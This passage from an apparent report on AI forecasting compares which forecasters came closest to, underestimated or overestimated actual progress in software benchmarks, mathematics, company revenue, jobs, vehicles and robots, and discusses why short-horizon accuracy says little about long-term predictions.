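| Domain | Closest to the result | Too slow | Too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software benchmarks | AI Digest's forecasters for 2025; Todd on time horizons | The panel's experts, superforecasters and public | *AI 2027* on SWE-bench Verified |
| Mathematics | Schmidt | AI researchers surveyed in 2024; Todd; Marcus | Nobody in these records |
| AI company revenue | *AI 2027* for 2025 | Superforecasters; AI Digest's forecasters; *AI 2027* for 2026 | Possibly Todd, who expected $225 billion by the end of 2026 |
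| Jobs and GDP | Most of the panel, which expected little effect so far | Nobody in these records | Altman on agents in 2025 |
| Vehicles | Brooks on most questions | Brooks on Waymo in San Francisco | Car and technology executives |
| Humanoids and home robots | Brooks, so far | Nobody in these records | Musk on Tesla's Optimus; Agility on sales of Digit |

No group's forecasts were the most accurate in every area. The people who were most reliable about cars and robots underestimated language models, and most of those who did well on software benchmarks have no comparable record on robots. AI researchers made the largest error in the table, on a question about their own field. Superforecasters did no better on AI software, although in the spring of 2026 they expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

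The table also compares forecasts of very different lengths. Brooks predicted up to 32 years ahead, while the panel's time horizon question covered eight months, and it is much easier to stay close to a trend over the shorter period.

Accurate near-term forecasts are also weak evidence that someone is right about the longer term. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every job by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. Both groups could follow benchmark trends, but they disagreed about what would happen once scores were high, and one year of results was not enough to show who was right.
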